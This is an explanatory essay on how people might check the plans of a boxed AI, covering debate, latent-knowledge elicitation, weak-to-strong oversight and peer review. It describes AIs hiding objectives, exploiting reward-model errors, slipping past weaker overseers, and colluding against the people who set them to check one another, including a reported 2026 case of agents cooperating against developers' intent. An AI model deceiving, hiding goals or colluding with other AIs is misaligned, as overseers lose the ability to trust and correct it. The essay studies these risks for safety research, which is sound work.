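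"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple AI that could see only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them while arguing for different digits.

Later experiments used language. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges answered 88 percent correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged COVID-19 claims roughly 10 percent more accurately with two opposing AI advisers than with one.

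These results show that debate can help people who lack information. In Khan's experiment, though, the judges could have answered the questions themselves if allowed to read the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried debates in which weaker AIs judged stronger ones, and found mixed results when the debaters had no text hidden from the judges. The operators of a boxed AI would face debaters that were both better informed and better at reasoning than they were.

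### Arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

Debate also assumes that the honest AI can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Christiano described cases where it can't. The dishonest AI makes a long argument that must contain a mistake, but neither AI knows where.

Suppose, for example, that a 1,000-digit number is the product of two large primes, and the dishonest AI claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The honest AI can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors. So it knows that at least one of the million claims is false but can't tell the judge which. If it picks a range at random, it will almost certainly pick one where the claim is true. A judge who understood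 the fast test would side with the honest AI anyway, but many practical questions may have no test that a judge could follow.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the rules to deal with this. One AI, the prover, breaks its main claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something the judge can check. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the mistake.

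The new rules also require the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion much. The argument about the million ranges isn't stable. If each claim independently has a 99.9999 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 37 percent. Raising each probability to 99.99999 percent increases it to about 90 percent. Nobody could estimate the probabilities precisely enough for such an argument to show anything.

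Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for stable arguments, an honest AI can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. This removes a serious theoretical obstacle, but some true and important conclusions may not have a stable argument, and the operators would have to do without them. The proof is also about idealised debaters. It doesn't show that training would produce AIs that follow the honest strategy or that people would judge the final points correctly.

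### Asking an AI what it expects to happen

The operators would need to do much less checking if they could ask the AI what its plan would do and rely on the answer. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, studied this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its main example, an AI controls the defences of a vault that contains a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal calculations could include the theft even though the predicted video looks normal.

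Developers could train a second program, a "reporter", to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where they knew the answer. But they might end up with either of two very different reporters:

| Kind of reporter | What it does | Its answer when people know what happened | Its answer when the camera fools people |
|---|---|---|---|
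| Direct translator | Reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond | Correct | "The diamond is gone" |
| Human simulator | Predicts what a person watching the video would believe | Correct | "The diamond is there" |

Both would get perfect scores in training, so developers can't tell from the scores which one they have. The operators most need the direct translator when a plan has effects they wouldn't notice, but they have no training examples of such cases. In *AGI ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky similarly says that nobody knows a rule about a webcam's picture that guarantees the world outside the picture is safe.

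The Center looked for a method that would work even in the worst case and didn't find one. Real systems may be easier. For example, an AI might learn the direct translator because it is simpler than the human simulator, which has to model a person as well as the vault, but nobody can yet guarantee that it would.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic tested a related task, finding a model's hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that developers use to score AI answers, and four teams investigated it without knowing this objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging evidence that people can discover some hidden aims, especially with full access to the system. But the model wasn't far more capable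 than the investigators, and the successful teams knew there was something to find.

### Oversight by a weaker system

Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a game between a stronger AI that tries to get away with something and a weaker one that tries to stop it. They rated ability with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated *D* points below an opponent wins with probability

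$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}.$$

A player 400 points weaker therefore wins about 9 percent of the time. But a gap in general ability doesn't produce the same gap in every game, so Engels and colleagues had AI models of different strengths play four oversight games. They then calculated the best results that an overseer could achieve through a chain of systems, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one and that one oversees the next. For a final system 400 points above the original overseer, the chances of success were:

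| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden traitors | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fell further when the overseen system was even stronger. Debate did much better than the other games, which suggests that the choice of method matters a lot, but oversight still failed almost half the time in Debate. Finding a backdoor, the task that most resembles looking for a hidden function in a plan, had one of the lowest success rates.

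A chain of overseers can help, but only up to a point. Suppose each overseer has an advantage worth 400 points, perhaps because it has more time or can inspect the other system's work. If it directly oversees a system 400 points stronger, it succeeds half the time. With one system in between, each of the two stages has a 76 percent chance of success, so both succeed about 58 percent of the time. With four stages, each has an 85 percent chance, but the chance that all four succeed falls to 52 percent. Without the advantage, adding stages only lowers the chance of success.

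These numbers come from games between 2025 models, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for a superintelligence. Elo ratings measure only who wins, not whether the losing overseer noticed enough to be suspicious. But the results count against assuming that people can oversee an arbitrarily capable AI just by adding more layers of oversight. They suggest that oversight is much more promising if the capability gap at each stage stays small and the overseer has a real advantage.

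### How well people review real work

Scientists have checked one another's work for centuries, but experiments on peer review show that they miss many flaws. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who returned reviews noticed two of the eight on average, and 16 percent noticed none. If ten reviewers each had an independent 25 percent chance of catching a particular flaw, at least one would catch it 94 percent of the time. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so the actual chance would be lower. But the reviewers in the study had little reason to spend weeks on one paper, whereas the operators might spend years on a pivotal plan.

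Automatic tests can be misleading too. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real programming tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged that none of that code was ready to use without changes. Some of it was poorly documented, for example, or had too few tests of its own. The model is now well out of date, but the experiment shows that code can pass automatic tests and still fall well short of what people wanted. It also partly supports Christiano, because experienced programmers could recognise the problems without rewriting the code themselves.

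Peter Kirgis and colleagues studied a harder kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents could do the engineering, but the authors rejected the research in both cases. So people who know a subject well can sometimes reject AI research even when the technical work is competent.

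The authors had a great advantage as reviewers, though, because they had already worked on the same questions, so they had done much of the work of making an answer before they started checking one. The operators of a boxed AI would be asking for research that nobody had done, so they would have no answer of their own to compare it with. We also can't estimate from two rejections how often reviewers would wrongly accept bad work, which is the error the operators have most reason to fear.

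Reviewing takes time even when reviewers are good at it. If an AI produces a hundred research papers a day and each one takes an expert two days to review, the laboratory needs 200 experts to keep up. The operators could ask for fewer papers, or let other AIs reject the worst ones first. But if AIs do most of the checking, the operators have to trust those AIs.

### Would a checking AI side with the proposer?

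Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable AIs would work together against the people who had set them to check one another. In *AGI ruin*, he argues that they could do this by reasoning about each other's code, which is how the designer and the checker in his staples-and-paperclips example could trust each other to keep their bargain. People couldn't join such a bargain, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He would expect 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

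Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that designers can prevent this. He returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he proposes dividing a large task among many systems. Some AIs would compete to propose plans, others would compete to find problems with them, and people would choose. Specialised AIs would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps while others monitored the work. Collusion is harder under some conditions than others:

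| Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plot survives if some refuse to join | One refusal exposes the plot |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Free communication | Few, restricted channels |
| Repeated dealings in which each sees what the others did | Single decisions that the others can't easily observe |
| Everyone knows the situation | Systems lack shared knowledge of the situation |

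Drexler thinks designers would want most of the conditions on the right anyway, because varied systems and independent critics give better answers. If ten checkers each had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a harmful plan, at least one would do so about 89 percent of the time. The operators wouldn't have to trust the checker that reported a flaw, as long as they could confirm the flaw.

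In an online exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky replied that it would be hubris to expect people to trick 20 much smarter minds into working against one another when all 20 would do better by cooperating. He accepted that people might keep weaker AIs from cooperating, but asked what such systems could do to stop someone else from building a stronger one. Drexler answered that they could help people design and test defences, which people could build before the dangerous systems arrived. His answer depends on whether a weak AI could do enough, which is disputed.

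Yudkowsky also thought it would be safer to build a single AI that thought only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that went off if it started thinking about minds. Drexler's approach has the drawback that AIs looking for one another's lies have to be good at thinking about deception, but a single AI would leave the operators without an independent critic.

Christiano doubts that early AIs will be able to reason about one another's code in this way. He expects them to be messy, so they would have to judge each other mainly by behaviour, as people do. If he is right, Yudkowsky's bargain is a problem for later, more capable systems. But AIs could also fail as checkers without making any bargain. Two copies of the same model might share a hidden goal or overlook the same flaw, in which case the second copy would add little protection.

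In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, AIs cooperated even though their developers meant them to work separately. The agents came from one company, were working on the same test and had found a way to communicate, so several of the conditions that Drexler warned about were present. We can't infer from this case what would happen among systems with different training, opposing goals and properly restricted channels. Researchers could study that by giving groups of checkers plans with known flaws, offering them rewards for staying silent, and counting how often at least one reports the flaw. But a sufficiently capable group might recognise the test and behave well until the plan was real.
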